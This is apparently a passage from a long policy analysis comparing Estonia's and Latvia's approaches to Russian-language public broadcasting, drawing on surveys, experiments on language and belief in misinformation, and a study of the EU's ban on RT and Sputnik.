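The researchers also changed the questionnaire by making Russian news portals a separate answer. People who mostly read Russian sites but had previously named Russian television could now choose the new category, which would reduce the figure for television even if their habits had not changed. This should not have affected the questions on trust in the same way, so the fall in trust is better evidence than the larger fall in use.

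While Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities, people may also have become less willing to tell an interviewer that they trusted Russian television. This reluctance would be stronger because the survey was for the government office, but many people answered online, where it tends to be weaker.

This evidence does not justify crediting either the ban or ETV+ alone. ETV+ had been on air for more than six years when the war began, yet 37 per cent of non-Estonians still named Kremlin channels among their main sources. It may, however, have given viewers an alternative to those channels. In late March, 36 per cent of non-Estonians named Estonian channels as the most reliable on the war, compared with 26 per cent for Russian channels, 24 per cent for Western ones and 15 per cent for Ukrainian ones.

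### ETV+ after the ban

ETV+ had record ratings in 2022, which Freedom House's *How Public Service Media in Estonia and Germany are Bridging Information Gaps* (2023) attributes partly to the ban on the channel's competitors. The government also gave more money to Russian-language journalism, both at ERR and at private outlets. ETV+ spent its share on a daily evening programme, a weekly programme on foreign affairs and a Russian version of ERR's video-on-demand service. Trust in ERR among Russian speakers rose but remained lower than among Estonians.

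The two strategies probably helped each other here, so that their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The ban weakened the competition that had kept ETV+ at 1.7 per cent of viewing time, and ETV+ gave displaced viewers a legal alternative in their own language. In the earlier example of susceptibility, by contrast, the second measure removed less than it would have alone. The effects combine differently here because a block on television changes what people choose to watch next as well as how much false information they see.

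ETV+ has problems that money does not easily solve. Ekaterina Taklaja, its editor-in-chief, told Freedom House that young Russian speakers have to study journalism in Estonian, and that the successful ones usually move to the larger Estonian-language outlets. Helle Tiikmaa, president of the Estonian Association of Journalists, said that programmes that might persuade people who believe Moscow can make viewers who already side with Estonia lose confidence in the channel. When the government removed a Soviet tank monument from Narva in August 2022, ETV+ invited officials, historians and local residents to discuss on a talk show how the authorities had handled it. If the channel had only defended the decision, it would probably have confirmed the suspicion that it was counter-propaganda.

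Estonia's commitment to Russian-language media has become less consistent. In June 2026 parliament banned the public showing of films and series dubbed into foreign languages, as Деловые ведомости's *Закон о языке обновлен* (2026) reports. Белкин's *Руководители СМИ Эстонии просят власти разрешить озвучку контента на русском* (2026), published on the Russian state news site Vesti, relays ERR's reporting that in September the heads of Estonia's largest media companies asked the government to reconsider. They warned that Russian-speaking viewers would leave for pirate sites and Russian media, and said that some foreign series on ETV+ had lost more than half of their audience. Vesti has an interest in such a story, so the figure needs confirmation from a source closer to the channel. If it is accurate, the law has weakened the part of the schedule that the people interviewed in 2015 wanted most.

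Commercial Russian-language media is shrinking too. TV3 Grupp Eesti decided to close its Russian-language radio station Star FM Plus on 1 December 2026 and give its frequencies to the group's other stations, according to Деловые ведомости's *C 1 декабря радиостанция Star FM Plus прекратит вещание* (2026). The public station Raadio 4 remains, and was the most popular Russian-language station in Estonia between April and September 2026, according to a survey reported in Daily Baltic's *Vikerraadio remains Estonia's most-listened-to radio station* (2026).

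### Latvia ends public broadcasting in Russian

Latvia also blocked Russian state-controlled television after the invasion and restricted hundreds of websites (Rožukalne, 2025). For almost four years it kept its own public media in Russian, including the radio station Latvian Radio 4, broadcasts on the television channel LTV-7, and a Russian version of the public news site.

Parliament had already decided to end them in September 2023, when it adopted a national security concept by 68 votes to 10, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Latvian Parliament supports ban on Russian-language media outlets activities from 2026* (2023). From 2026, public media were to produce content only in Latvian and in languages of the "European cultural space". The concept defined this space as the countries that belong to the EU or the European Economic Area or are candidates to join the EU, so it included Ukrainian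 but excluded Russian. In May 2025, parliament also removed Russian from the second foreign languages that schools may teach, according to Eurac Research's *When language becomes security*.

Russian broadcasts on LTV-7 ended in 2025. Latvian Radio 4 closed on 1 January 2026, when the regulator revoked its licence at the request of its owner, Latvian Public Media (LSM), according to BB.LV's *LR4 will sound on air for the last day*. The station had a regular weekly audience of more than 120,000, according to Newman's Media Diversity Institute article, *Is the media failing Russian speakers in Europe?* That would be about 17 per cent of Latvia's native Russian speakers, if all the listeners were native speakers. The figure cannot be compared directly with the 40 per cent weekly reach of ETV+, because listeners and viewers may have been counted differently.

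LSM continued some of its work in Russian at first. Its website still carried some Russian content, its Russian-language YouTube channel had more subscribers than any of its other channels, and a new newsroom in Latgale, the eastern region that borders Russia and Belarus, adapted material for Russian speakers there.

The Constitutional Court then ruled that the requirement for public media to produce programmes in minority languages was unconstitutional. Members of the National Alliance and United List parliamentary groups had argued that it undermined the position of Latvian as the only official language. According to The Baltic Times' *Regulation on public media content in minority languages is unconstitutional* (2026), the court reasoned that public media content must essentially be in Latvian, because Latvian is the common language of democratic participation for everyone, including minorities.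 The state may depart from this only to fulfil other constitutional duties. How much it owes a minority depends on that minority's situation, including its size and its access to media in its own language. The court found that Russian was "self-sufficient" in Latvia because commercial outlets and foreign channels already offered plenty of content in it.

The law therefore allowed public media to produce Russian programmes that the Russian-speaking minority did not need, without ensuring that smaller minorities got the support they needed. The court declared the law invalid from 1 May 2027.

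But the court also held that public media must give people objective information about essential national matters in minority languages, including Russian, as part of the state's duty to protect its own security. This information must be targeted, necessary and proportionate to the threat, and must not weaken the position of Latvian.

The culture minister, Nauris Puntulis, wanted to go further. "What does 'reduction' mean? It must disappear entirely", he told a parliamentary committee, according to Sichirliiscaia's *Latvia to Close the Russian-Language Division of Its Public Media Outlet*. On 1 October 2026 parliament voted 55 to 24 to let LSM produce Russian content only during an emergency, under a state of exception, or to counter false information that threatens democracy and the state. LSM must weigh the nature and intensity of the threat each time, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvian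 parliament limits Russian-language content at public media* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Daily Baltic's *LSM to end Russian-language output from January 2027* (2026) reports that the law will lead to layoffs and that LSM board member Ieva Aile said the broadcaster still needed to improve its reach among minority communities.

### One language space, or an audience left to others

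The case for Latvia's decision is that public money for Russian programmes might maintain a division that the state wants to end, whether or not Latvian Radio 4 misinformed people. Russian speakers and Latvian speakers who get their news in different languages may follow different events and share few facts about their own country. In Estonia, Lauk and Jõesaar put the overlap between the two information spaces below 10 per cent. Latvian also has no other country to sustain it, while Russian is the language of a neighbouring state with more than 140 million people. Supporters can add that the government does not ban private media in Russian. Its media adviser, Karlis Dagilis, told Newman that radio, television, internet and press were free to publish in all languages.

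Whether the policy works depends on which outlets the audience turns to. Opponents of a Russian-language channel in Estonia also expected people to learn the national language and switch to its media, but after two decades only 14 per cent of non-Estonians preferred Estonian-language outlets. Latvia is pushing the change harder, through schools as well as the media, so more people may switch there. But changing the schools will mostly not help people who are 60 now, and in Estonia people of that age relied most on Moscow television.

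Anna Stroja, the editor of Latvian Radio 4, argued before its closure that "language is only a tool, what matters is the content". She asked where her listeners would go and how the government would make an urgent announcement to all residents. The law partly addresses her concerns by allowing Russian during emergencies, but the broadcaster would then have to reach an audience that had found other sources months or years earlier, with no time to rebuild trust. The exception for countering falsehoods has the same weakness, because a correction reduces acceptance of a falsehood only among people who encounter the correction and believe it.

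The court's finding of self-sufficiency concerns how much Russian-language content there is, but epistemic security also depends on how reliable that content is. Rožukalne cites an investigation which found that the newspaper MK Latvija, a local version of a Moscow tabloid, spread Russian propaganda narratives and avoided reporting the invasion. Another investigation she cites found that two Russian-language portals in Daugavpils, Latvia's second-largest city, received substantial money from the city council and promoted content favourable to local politicians. Chayka, an independent Russian-language portal in the same city that supports the EU and Ukraine, has gained readers but lost income. Its editor told Newman that it could not get state grants and that local firms were afraid to advertise with it. Commercial supply in a small country can also disappear when it suits a company, as the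 case of Star FM Plus shows.

Measured by the information score, removing a reliable station does more harm when the alternatives are worse. Suppose a listener hears 100 news items a month, 70 on Latvian Radio 4 and 30 elsewhere, and the only false items are 10 of those 30. The false share of her news is 10 per cent. If she replaces the station with more of the other sources in the same proportions, it rises to 33 per cent. If she replaces it with reliable news in Latvian, it stays at 10 per cent, but she can do that only if her Latvian is good enough to follow the news.

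Ending public news in Russian might also seem to confirm Russian propaganda about Russophobia in Latvia. Leonid Slutsky, a senior Russian member of parliament, has already said that Russophobia in Latvia borders on fascism. In an experiment, stories about Russophobia made Latvia's Russian speakers feel more discriminated against, so real grievances may make such stories easier to believe. Supporters of the policy can answer that Moscow will make such accusations whatever Latvia does.

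In October 2026, the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT weighed strengthening the Latvian language against the risk that some of the Russian-speaking audience, particularly in Latgale and along the border, would turn to Russian and Belarusian media. LA.LV summarised the analysis in *Lietuviešu mediji šaubīgi skatās uz Latvijas sabiedriskā medija pārmaiņām*.

### What Latvia's Russian speakers did

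The best evidence on how people responded to the channel bans comes from group discussions with Russian speakers in every region of Latvia. *Ierobežoti kanāli un stabila auditorija* ("Limited channels and a stable audience", 2025) sorts participants into active followers of the news, "news-snack" users with a partial interest, and the largely uninterested. The bans changed participants' habits and led them to look for more reliable or simply alternative sources of information, culture and a sense of identity. Some linked these changes to a growing distrust of mass media and scepticism towards journalists, but most participants felt well informed.

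Group discussions can show what kinds of response exist, but not how common each is. Feeling well informed is also weak evidence, since people who rely on propaganda often feel the same. The distrust improves the information score if it extends only to Moscow's channels, but if it extends to all journalists, it is spillover and would lower acceptance of reliable news.

Stroja told Newman that internet users in Daugavpils used VPNs to read Russian-language news from Belarus, whose media follow Moscow's line. She blamed the government for this substitution, which resembles the use of antennas in Narva. She is an informed observer, but she was defending her station and gave no numbers. People who install a VPN are probably more determined than average, so VPN use could be common among former viewers of the blocked channels who follow politics closely and rare among those who watched for entertainment.

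The only audience figures since Latvian Radio 4 closed cover the whole country. Daily Baltic's *Latvian Radio 2 leads radio listening in Latvia* (2026) reports that 57.3 per cent of residents aged 16 to 74 listened to the radio every day in the winter and spring of 2026, and that the daily audience was stable from a year earlier. Radio had 1.189 million weekly listeners, and people who listened did so for eight minutes longer a day than before. If all of Latvian Radio 4's 120,000 weekly listeners had given up radio, the weekly audience would have fallen by as much as eight percentage points. The stable daily audience makes that unlikely, so most of them probably moved to other stations or already listened to them.

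The published figures are not broken down by language, so it is unclear whether the former listeners moved to Latvian public radio, as the government hoped, to the commercial Russian-language station Baltkom, to music, or to stations from across the border. The survey also leaves out everyone over 74, who probably made up a good part of the station's audience.

### What a fair comparison would need

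The two countries did not simply choose opposite strategies, because each combined supply and suppression differently at different times.

| Period | Public broadcasting in Russian | General block on Russian state channels |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, 2015 to February 2022 | ETV+ and Raadio 4 | No |
| Estonia since February 2022 | ETV+ and Raadio 4, with more money | Yes |
| Latvia, 2022 to 2025 | Radio, television (until 2025) and online | Yes |
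| Latvia, 2026 | Online only | Yes |
| Latvia from 2027 | In exceptional cases only | Yes |

Estonia and Latvia both had a block in place after 2022, so comparing them today tests what public broadcasting in Russian adds to a block, not whether the block itself was worthwhile.

Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the decision from older differences between the countries. The usual method is to compare changes, not levels:

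effect = (Latvia after − Latvia before) − (Estonia after − Estonia before)

Suppose the share of accurate reports that Russian speakers accept falls from 50 to 44 per cent in Latvia and from 50 to 48 per cent in Estonia. The estimated effect of Latvia's decision is then −4 percentage points. This method assumes that the two countries would have changed by the same amount if Latvia had kept its programmes. Estonia's dubbing ban, the closure of Star FM Plus and Latvia's planned increase in sales tax on Russian books and periodicals, from 5 to 21 per cent in 2026, make that doubtful. Latvian speakers in Latvia could be a second comparison group, since events such as an election or a recession would affect them too.

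The "before" measurement is urgent. Latvian Radio 4 has been off the air for eleven months, so a survey now would cover its audience only after the closure. LSM's website and YouTube channel will offer regular Russian content until the end of December 2026, which leaves a few weeks to interview their users before then.

Existing studies mostly record which channels people name and whether they trust them. A better survey would show Russian speakers in both countries the same mixture of true and false reports, including practical domestic facts such as a change to pensions, and record what they believe and what they admit not knowing. Viewing records would show whether people replaced a lost source or added a new one. Interviewers should offer Russian as well as the national language, and include people over 74. The sample should be large enough to examine Lauk and Jõesaar's four groups separately,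 because an average across them could hide a gain for fluent speakers of the national language and a loss for everyone else. FES (2023), a German political foundation's survey of Estonia's Russian speakers, likewise distinguishes Estonian citizens, Russian citizens and people who hold neither passport.

Ordinary national surveys include too few Russian speakers to detect a five-point effect. By the formula above, researchers would need roughly 3,100 Russian speakers per country in each round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one, if they questioned new people each time. The Estonian survey of March 2022 probably included fewer than 400, enough to detect only effects of about 14 points or more. Questioning the same people in both rounds would reduce the required number to around 1,250 if their answers in the two rounds were strongly correlated (at 0.6).

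Even a large survey could miss the effect if it measured only the average. If 17 per cent of Russian speakers lost their regular station and their acceptance of reliable news fell by 10 points, the average for all Russian speakers would fall by only 1.7 points. That drop would still matter, because it is close to the break-even gain of 1.6 points. Researchers would find the effect more easily by following former listeners and comparing the change in their beliefs with the change among similar non-listeners.

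Early evidence would also tend to favour Estonia's decision. The harm from losing reliable news could appear within months, but the benefit that Latvia's government expects, a population that shares a language and the news in it, would not appear until today's schoolchildren have grown up, at the earliest. A survey in 2028 could find that Russian speakers in Latvia know less than those in Estonia, but it would not show whether their children will know more.

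## Whether the language of the news changes belief

Estonia and Latvia disagree about what public news in Russian adds for people who could learn to follow the news in the national language. One possibility is that people find news more believable in their own language. Researchers tested this in Ukraine, where almost everyone reports a good command of both Ukrainian and Russian. If readers understand both versions of an article, any difference in belief must come mainly from what the language signals to them.

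### The same article in Ukrainian or Russian

*How Language Shapes Belief in Misinformation* (Erlich, Aslett and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-week experiment run from May to July 2024. Reviewers approved the analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder for the researchers to present a chance result as the one they had expected.

Each Tuesday the researchers took the previous day's most popular article from each of five lists of news sites. Most of the lists covered political sites known for unreliable news, and the others covered mainstream outlets. Three professional fact-checkers rated each article, and the researchers used the most common verdict. On Wednesday that week's participants received the five articles, each in Ukrainian or Russian, chosen at random. They had until Friday to rate each one from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). The news was two to four days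 old when they rated it, whereas most earlier experiments used falsehoods that fact-checkers had exposed months or years before.

Of the 1,897 participants, 1,116 preferred Ukrainian and 781 preferred Russian. Erlich and colleagues expected both groups to be warier of false articles in the language they liked less. People who preferred Russian might distrust Ukrainian as the language of a majority whose media portray them badly, and people who preferred Ukrainian might connect Russian with enemy propaganda. Only the people who preferred Ukrainian behaved as expected. The table gives the effects in points on the four-point scale.

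| Comparison | False articles | True articles | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less-preferred language, all participants | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.09 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Russian version, people who prefer Ukrainian | −0.18 | similar fall | no clear change |
| Ukrainian version, people who prefer Russian | +0.15 | no clear change | −0.15 |
| Tips on spotting false news, all participants | −0.12 | similar fall | 0.00 |

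Both groups found false articles more believable in Ukrainian. Erlich and colleagues suggest that people have learned to treat Ukrainian as a sign of accurate reporting. This habit would help them if news in Ukrainian is more accurate on average, but it does not help them tell a true Ukrainian article from a false one. The effects are small. A fall of 0.18 is equivalent to about one reader in six moving down one step on the scale.

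People who preferred Russian believed true articles about equally in either language. This gives some support to Latvia's policy, since it suggests bilingual Russian speakers would not reject accurate news just because it came in the state language. But Ukraine's Russian speakers were living under Russian attack, and many who once preferred Russian had already switched to Ukrainian. Erlich and colleagues think pressing Ukrainian-language news on those who still prefer Russian would probably not make them more resistant to misinformation.

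### Why only ten articles were false

The researchers chose the 50 articles for their popularity, before anyone had checked them. Fact-checkers rated 37 true and 10 false or misleading, and could not decide on the other three. Of the 50, 38 came from unreliable sites, and at least 25 of those were true. Blocking these sites would therefore have removed at least two and a half true popular articles for every false or misleading one, though a true article can still be slanted.

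With so few false articles, the main results rest on 1,869 ratings by 1,325 people. The effect among people who preferred Russian is the less certain one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.29. That interval mostly reflects the number of ratings, and a different set of ten false articles might have produced another result. The fall in discernment among people who preferred Russian was significant in the main analysis but not in the alternative versions. The effect among people who preferred Ukrainian held up in every version.

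Two further tests of the explanation were inconclusive. People who preferred Russian did not become warier of false articles in Ukrainian the more they distrusted the government, but too few of them trusted the government for a good comparison. Among people who preferred Ukrainian, those with strongly anti-Russian views were clearly warier of Russian versions, but few participants held other views.

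Half of the participants also read Facebook's short tips on spotting false news before they rated the articles. In the United States and India, the same tips had made people better at telling false news from mainstream news. In Ukraine, they lowered belief in both false and true articles. The effect was more than twice as large among people who could answer questions about the tips afterwards.

The information score shows how much this spillover matters. Suppose that a measure lowers acceptance of both true and false items by the same amount d. The change in the score is then

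m × d − (1 − m) × d = (2m − 1) × d

where m is the false share of a person's news. This is positive only if more than half of the news is false. Tips of this kind would lower the score even for the invented audience whose news is 40 per cent propaganda, provided that a step on the four-point scale means the same change in acceptance for true and false articles.

### Sputnik Latvia's stories

The research in Ukraine varied the language of an article, whereas the experiments in Latvia varied the article and gave everyone a text in their own language. *Life through grey-tinted glasses* (Hoyle, Wagnsson and colleagues, 2023) tested two articles from the Kremlin-financed outlet Sputnik Latvia in October 2022, with 765 ethnic Latvians and Russian speakers, including control groups. One article portrayed the Latvian army as weak and short of recruits, and the other described outrage at a care worker's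 low salary. The control groups read neutral texts on the same subjects.

The articles made both groups angrier, by about 0.65 standard deviations among Latvians and 0.36 among Russian speakers. Average political trust fell by nearly the same amount in both groups (0.25 points among Latvians and 0.21 among Russian speakers). After the researchers adjusted for traits such as age and trust in the media, the fall was clear only among Russian speakers. The groups may not differ, however, since a formal comparison of their overall responses found no significant difference.

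The clearest difference was that Russian speakers rated the articles as more realistic than Latvians did, by about half a standard deviation. In small discussion groups, both Latvians and Russian speakers soon guessed that the articles were pro-Kremlin. The Latvians dismissed them as nonsense, while several Russian speakers said the origin did not change their opinion. These differences may come from experience and politics as much as language, and nobody tested whether the Russian speakers would have believed the same articles less in Latvian.

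Unexpectedly, Russian speakers thought the neutral texts portrayed Latvian institutions as failing almost as much as the Sputnik articles did, whereas Latvians saw a large difference between the two. A plain report of low salaries may be enough to confirm what a distrustful reader already thinks. Among readers of the neutral texts, Russian speakers' political trust was 1.2 points lower than Latvians', a gap several times larger than the difference in trust between readers of the neutral texts and readers of the Sputnik articles.

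The second experiment in *Weapons of mass division* (Hoyle, Powell and colleagues, 2024), with 268 Russian speakers, used stories about Russophobia. Such stories made up 80 of the 300 Sputnik Latvia articles the researchers had sampled. People who read the stories agreed more that Russian speakers face discrimination, averaging 4.96 on a seven-point scale against 4.38 in the control group. Their identification with other Russian speakers averaged 4.22 against 4.00, and self-esteem did not differ clearly.

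The stories were rarely outright false. They covered real policies, mainly the switch to Latvian in schools and the restrictions on Russian media, but left out context and used hostile language. A fact-checker would find little to correct in them, and each new restriction on Russian media gives Sputnik another story. The control group read much the same facts in neutral language, so the experiment is also a rough test of replacing Sputnik's version with a plain report. By that test, the plain report did better. However, the experiment had no group that read nothing, and the researchers measured responses only immediately after reading.

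### Russian speakers in Kazakhstan

An audience may also share a language with a powerful foreign source. Most people in Kazakhstan can speak and read Russian, and from 2021 to 2023, 41 to 47 per cent of survey respondents used it at home, about twice the share who were ethnic Russians. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of language from that of ethnicity better there than in the Baltic states.

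*Language Affinity, Russian Media and Sanctions Evasion* (Tkachenko, Karpa and colleagues, 2025) uses six rounds of a national telephone survey, two from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and four from after it. Before the invasion, people who spoke Russian at home viewed Russia no more favourably than other people of similar age, education and ethnicity did, and they viewed the United States more favourably. After the invasion, a gap of 13 percentage points opened between the two groups in their opinion of Russia.

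The researchers call this a pro-Russian shift, but it was a relative one. Russian speakers also became less favourable to Russia after the invasion, though by much less than other people. In the whole sample, the share with a favourable opinion of Russia fell from 70.5 per cent in 2021 to 51 per cent in 2022, then rose to 57 per cent in 2023. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that it fell by about 22 points among people who did not speak Russian at home and 9 points among those who did.

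They were also 11 percentage points more likely to call the invasion justified, an opinion that 26 per cent of the whole sample held. The gap was 10 points when the researchers left out ethnic Russians. But nobody could ask about the invasion before it happened, so the change over time is clear only for general opinions of countries.

Searches on Yandex, a Russian search engine, suggest how the gap may have opened. Searches for news of the war rose most in regions with many Russian speakers, as did searches for Yandex News, which carried pro-Kremlin reporting. Searches for the BBC and Euronews in Russian hardly rose. But Yandex handles only about 15 per cent of searches in Kazakhstan, and people who searched for an outlet did not necessarily believe it.

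In November 2023 the researchers surveyed another 4,904 people, recruited through Instagram. They asked for each person's four main news sources and counted how many were Russian. People who already sympathise with Russia may choose Russian media, so the researchers used a technique called instrumental variables. They predicted how much Russian media each person followed from her daily use of Russian, then compared opinions using that prediction. The method works only if, among people of the same ethnicity and with the same knowledge of Russian, daily use of the language affects opinions about the war through the media alone. That is doubtful, because people who speak Russian at home and at work also hear what their friends and relatives think.

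By this estimate, each additional Russian source made people 18 percentage points more likely to say that helping Russia avoid sanctions was justified. The figure is probably too high. At that rate, four Russian sources would add 72 points, but the simple difference between people with and without any Russian source was 12 points.

The effect on support for the invasion was not statistically significant. Each additional source made people 23 points less likely to say outright that the invasion was unjustified, but a third of participants declined to answer the question. The researchers therefore also ran a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody has to reveal a view on any one statement. A random half of participants see a list that includes the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two halves' average counts gives the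 share who agree with it. Approval of avoiding sanctions was again higher among users of Russian media, by 6.5 points, but approval of the invasion was not.

Tkachenko and colleagues also cite a study from Latvia that is closer to a test of factual belief. Russian television had discredited Western vaccines, and vaccination rates among Latvia's ethnic Russians fell significantly as a result.

### Spanish-language news in the United States

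Spanish speakers in the United States make a useful contrast because no hostile neighbour dominates their news. Between 1994 and 2002, the number of metropolitan areas with local television news in Spanish rose from 14 to 25. In *Media Markets and Localism*, Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel (2008) compared changes in voter turnout in areas that gained such news with changes elsewhere. Turnout among Hispanic citizens rose by 5.1 percentage points in years without a presidential election. There was no significant gain in presidential years, when national media dominate, or among other citizens. The published version (Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel 2009) puts the gain at 5 to 10 points.

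Comprehension cannot explain all of this. Where no local news in Spanish was available, 62 per cent of Hispanic viewers watched local news in English. Where it was available, 41 per cent watched in English and about a quarter in Spanish, so the total audience was barely larger. People there also watched fewer news programmes overall. The content may have mattered more. During the 2004 campaign, 31 per cent of election stories on Spanish-language television discussed Latino issues, compared with 2.5 per cent of those in English. In some cities the Spanish-language stations also gave more practical information about registering and voting.

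Velez and Newman (2019), in *Tuning In, Not Turning Out*, found nearly the opposite. They compared Latinos living just inside and just outside the reach of Spanish-language television signals, who should otherwise be similar. Those with access voted less, took part less in civic life and knew less about politics. The two results may be compatible, because the first study examined local news and the second examined whole stations, which mostly show other programmes. An extra channel in a familiar language can therefore draw people away from the news as well as towards it.

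More recent experiments kept the language constant. *Niches and Vacuums* reports three field experiments with about 1,160 Spanish-speaking Latinos. Some followed non-profit local outlets that deliver news in Spanish through channels such as WhatsApp, and others followed commercial Spanish-language media. Outside election periods, the non-profit outlets raised knowledge of local politics and trust in the media. During a presidential election, these gains shrank and some reversed.

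*Community-Centered Outlets Empower and Inform Latinos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2023) is a researcher's account of their own eight-week trial of such outlets with more than 350 people. Participants who followed the non-profit outlets felt better qualified to take part in politics, and knew as much about national events as those who followed traditional ones. In a preliminary survey of 1,829 Spanish speakers, only 30 per cent agreed that Spanish-language news was accurate, so news in a person's own language does not automatically win their trust.

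Getting news in their own language does not automatically protect people from falsehoods. Abrajano, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *How reliance on Spanish-language social media predicts beliefs in false political narratives*, surveyed 1,116 Latinos around the 2022 midterm elections. Those who got news from Spanish-language social media were 11 percentage points more likely to believe seven false political stories than those who used social media in English, even when the researchers held home language constant. The two groups hardly differed on five true stories, so those who used Spanish-language social media were worse at telling true from false. The margin of error puts the 11-point gap anywhere from 1 to 20 points, and the researchers cannot rule out that people who choose Spanish-language social media were already more likely to believe such stories. Weaker fact-checking in Spanish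 may also have left more falsehoods in circulation.

*Latino-Targeted Misinformation and the Power of Factual Corrections* (2022) describes an experiment in which false stories made Latinos' beliefs less accurate, whether or not they used or trusted Latino media. Fact checks removed the effect. Spanish-language outlets can publish such checks, but the result suggests that they have to address the particular falsehood and that general news in Spanish is not enough.

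### Comprehension, recognition and competition

A minority-language service may help because people understand it, because they recognise themselves in it and trust it, or because it competes with a foreign source in the same language. Each explanation calls for a different service.

If comprehension is the main obstacle, translating the news would be enough. The experiment in Ukraine cannot show how much comprehension matters, because its participants understood both languages, but nearly half of Estonia's Russian speakers belong to groups that mostly do not speak Estonian. Subtitles or a Russian edition of the national news would be a cheap remedy for them, and an AI assistant could translate some of it if its answers in Russian were reliable.

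If recognition matters more, a translated bulletin from Tallinn would do little for viewers in Narva. The Spanish-language news that produced gains also reported on its audience's own concerns, and participants in ETV+'s focus groups said they watched mainly for local content. A service of this kind needs its own reporters, and it has to cover grievances such as the language reforms in schools or leave them to outlets like Sputnik.

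Competition is the hardest of the three to meet, because the service has to be where people look when something happens abroad. Most domestic outlets in Kazakhstan, including those in Russian, covered the war neutrally or with moderate criticism of Russia, yet Russian speakers still turned to Russian sites for news. This weakens the Latvian court's reasoning that Russian is "self-sufficient" because plenty of content exists in it, since the amount of content does not determine which source people find first. If a government blocks the foreign source, this argument for a public service is weaker, but only for people who do not get around the block.

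Researchers could separate the first two explanations at modest cost by randomly sending Russian speakers in Estonia one of three weekly newsletters: national news in Estonian, the same news in Russian, or the Russian version with added local reporting. The difference between the first two would measure the effect of language, and the difference among readers fluent in Estonian would show how much of that effect is not due to comprehension. The difference between the two Russian versions would measure the value of local reporting. To test competition, the researchers would have to repeat the trial among regular viewers of Moscow television and ask about the war as well as pensions.

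## The European Union's ban on RT and Sputnik

Blocking a foreign source helps only if most of its audience neither gets round the block nor finds a similar source. The surveys in Estonia could not separate the effect of the country's block from that of the invasion of Ukraine. The European Union's ban on two Russian state outlets, RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik, allows a better comparison because people in the United Kingdom and Switzerland followed the news of the same invasion, but those countries left the outlets' Twitter accounts open for the first two weeks of the ban.

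### The ban and the court case

On 1 March 2022 the Council of the EU adopted Decision 2022/351 and Regulation 2022/350, which suspended broadcasting by Sputnik and by RT in all its languages. The ban took effect the next day and covered television, radio, satellite, cable, internet providers and social media. It was legally a sanction, added to the regulation that already contained the EU's measures against Russia over Ukraine. The Council argued that the outlets were "essential and instrumental" in supporting the invasion and threatened public order in the EU. Like Estonia's regulator, the Council acted against whole outlets rather than particular reports.

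Member states normally regulate the media themselves, and the European Federation of Journalists called the ban "a complete break with democratic guarantees". RT France sued, but the EU's General Court upheld the ban on 27 July 2022 in *RT France v Council*. According to *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026), the court treated the ban as a proportionate restriction of freedom of expression, which Article 11 of the EU Charter protects. The judges also drew on the prohibition of "propaganda for war" in international law. The legal scholar Björnstjern Baade had defended the ban on that ground but thought the argument would not easily apply to other outlets. In May 2024 the Council nevertheless banned four more outlets linked to Russia.

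RT and Sputnik had an audience on Twitter (now X). Caesmann and colleagues mapped who mentioned whom in tweets about the war and found the two outlets about as central as Der Spiegel and more central than Le Monde. They chose the comparison outlets by hand, so the comparison is rough. After the ban, mentions of RT and Sputnik fell by more than half in the EU and rose by about a third in the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

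### Separating the ban from the war

Caesmann and colleagues analysed 677,780 tweets about the war, posted from 22 February to 15 March 2022 by 146,633 users in Austria, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled each tweet pro-Russia, neutral or anti-Russia and listed up to five topics.

The study counted a tweet as pro-Russia if it supported or justified Russia's side or aligned with Russia's interests. That includes opinions, such as the view that NATO provoked the war, so the study measures slant rather than falsehood. An appendix comes closer to measuring misinformation by matching the tweets to 26 false stories about the war recorded by EUvsDisinfo, the EU's disinformation tracker. All ten measures of the stories' spread fell after the ban.

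To isolate the ban's effect, the researchers used a triple-difference design, which compares users before and after the ban, inside and outside the EU, and with and without a connection to the outlets. Connected users, who made up 6.2 per cent of the sample, had retweeted, replied to or mentioned RT or Sputnik before the ban, or had interacted with someone who had. The invented figures below show how the calculation works.

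| Group | Pro-Russia tweets per 100 users a day, before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, connected | 50 | 36 | 0.72 |
| EU, not connected | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Outside the EU, connected | 50 | 55 | 1.10 |
| Outside the EU, not connected | 20 | 22 | 1.10 |

If the arrival of refugees turned everyone in the EU against Russia, both EU groups would tweet less in Russia's favour. Dividing 0.72 by 0.90 removes that shared change and leaves 0.80. Connected users might also react to a war differently from other users wherever they live, but the same division outside the EU gives 1.00, so they did not in this case. The estimated effect is 0.80 ÷ 1.00, a fall of 20 per cent.

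### Fewer pro-Russia tweets and no replacement

Connected users in the EU posted 21.7 per cent fewer pro-Russia tweets than they would have without the ban. They had averaged one such tweet every two days, so this is about one fewer tweet every nine days. The groups had followed similar trends before the ban, and the estimated effect was negative on most days of the two weeks after it.

Among all EU users, pro-Russia tweets fell by 13.6 per cent relative to users outside the EU. This figure is less certain, because a change of mood across the EU could have caused part of the fall. However, the fall was about 22 per cent among users close to the outlets and only about 8 per cent among those further away, and anti-Russia tweets did not change. Both results count against that explanation.

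The mix of tweets that people could read changed less than these percentages suggest. Among EU users who posted at least one pro-Russia tweet during the period, such tweets made up about 36 per cent of their war tweets before the ban and, the estimates imply, about 33 per cent afterwards. Suppose, generously to the ban, that every pro-Russia tweet was false, every other tweet was reliable, and readers accepted 30 per cent of the false tweets and 60 per cent of the reliable ones. The information score would then rise by 2.4 points. Raising acceptance of reliable news by just under 4 points would have the same effect.

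The main result depends heavily on France. RT had a French-language service, and France supplied more of the connected users than any other country. Without France, the estimated fall among connected users shrinks to about 10 per cent and is no longer clearly different from zero. Leaving out any of the other four EU countries changes little.

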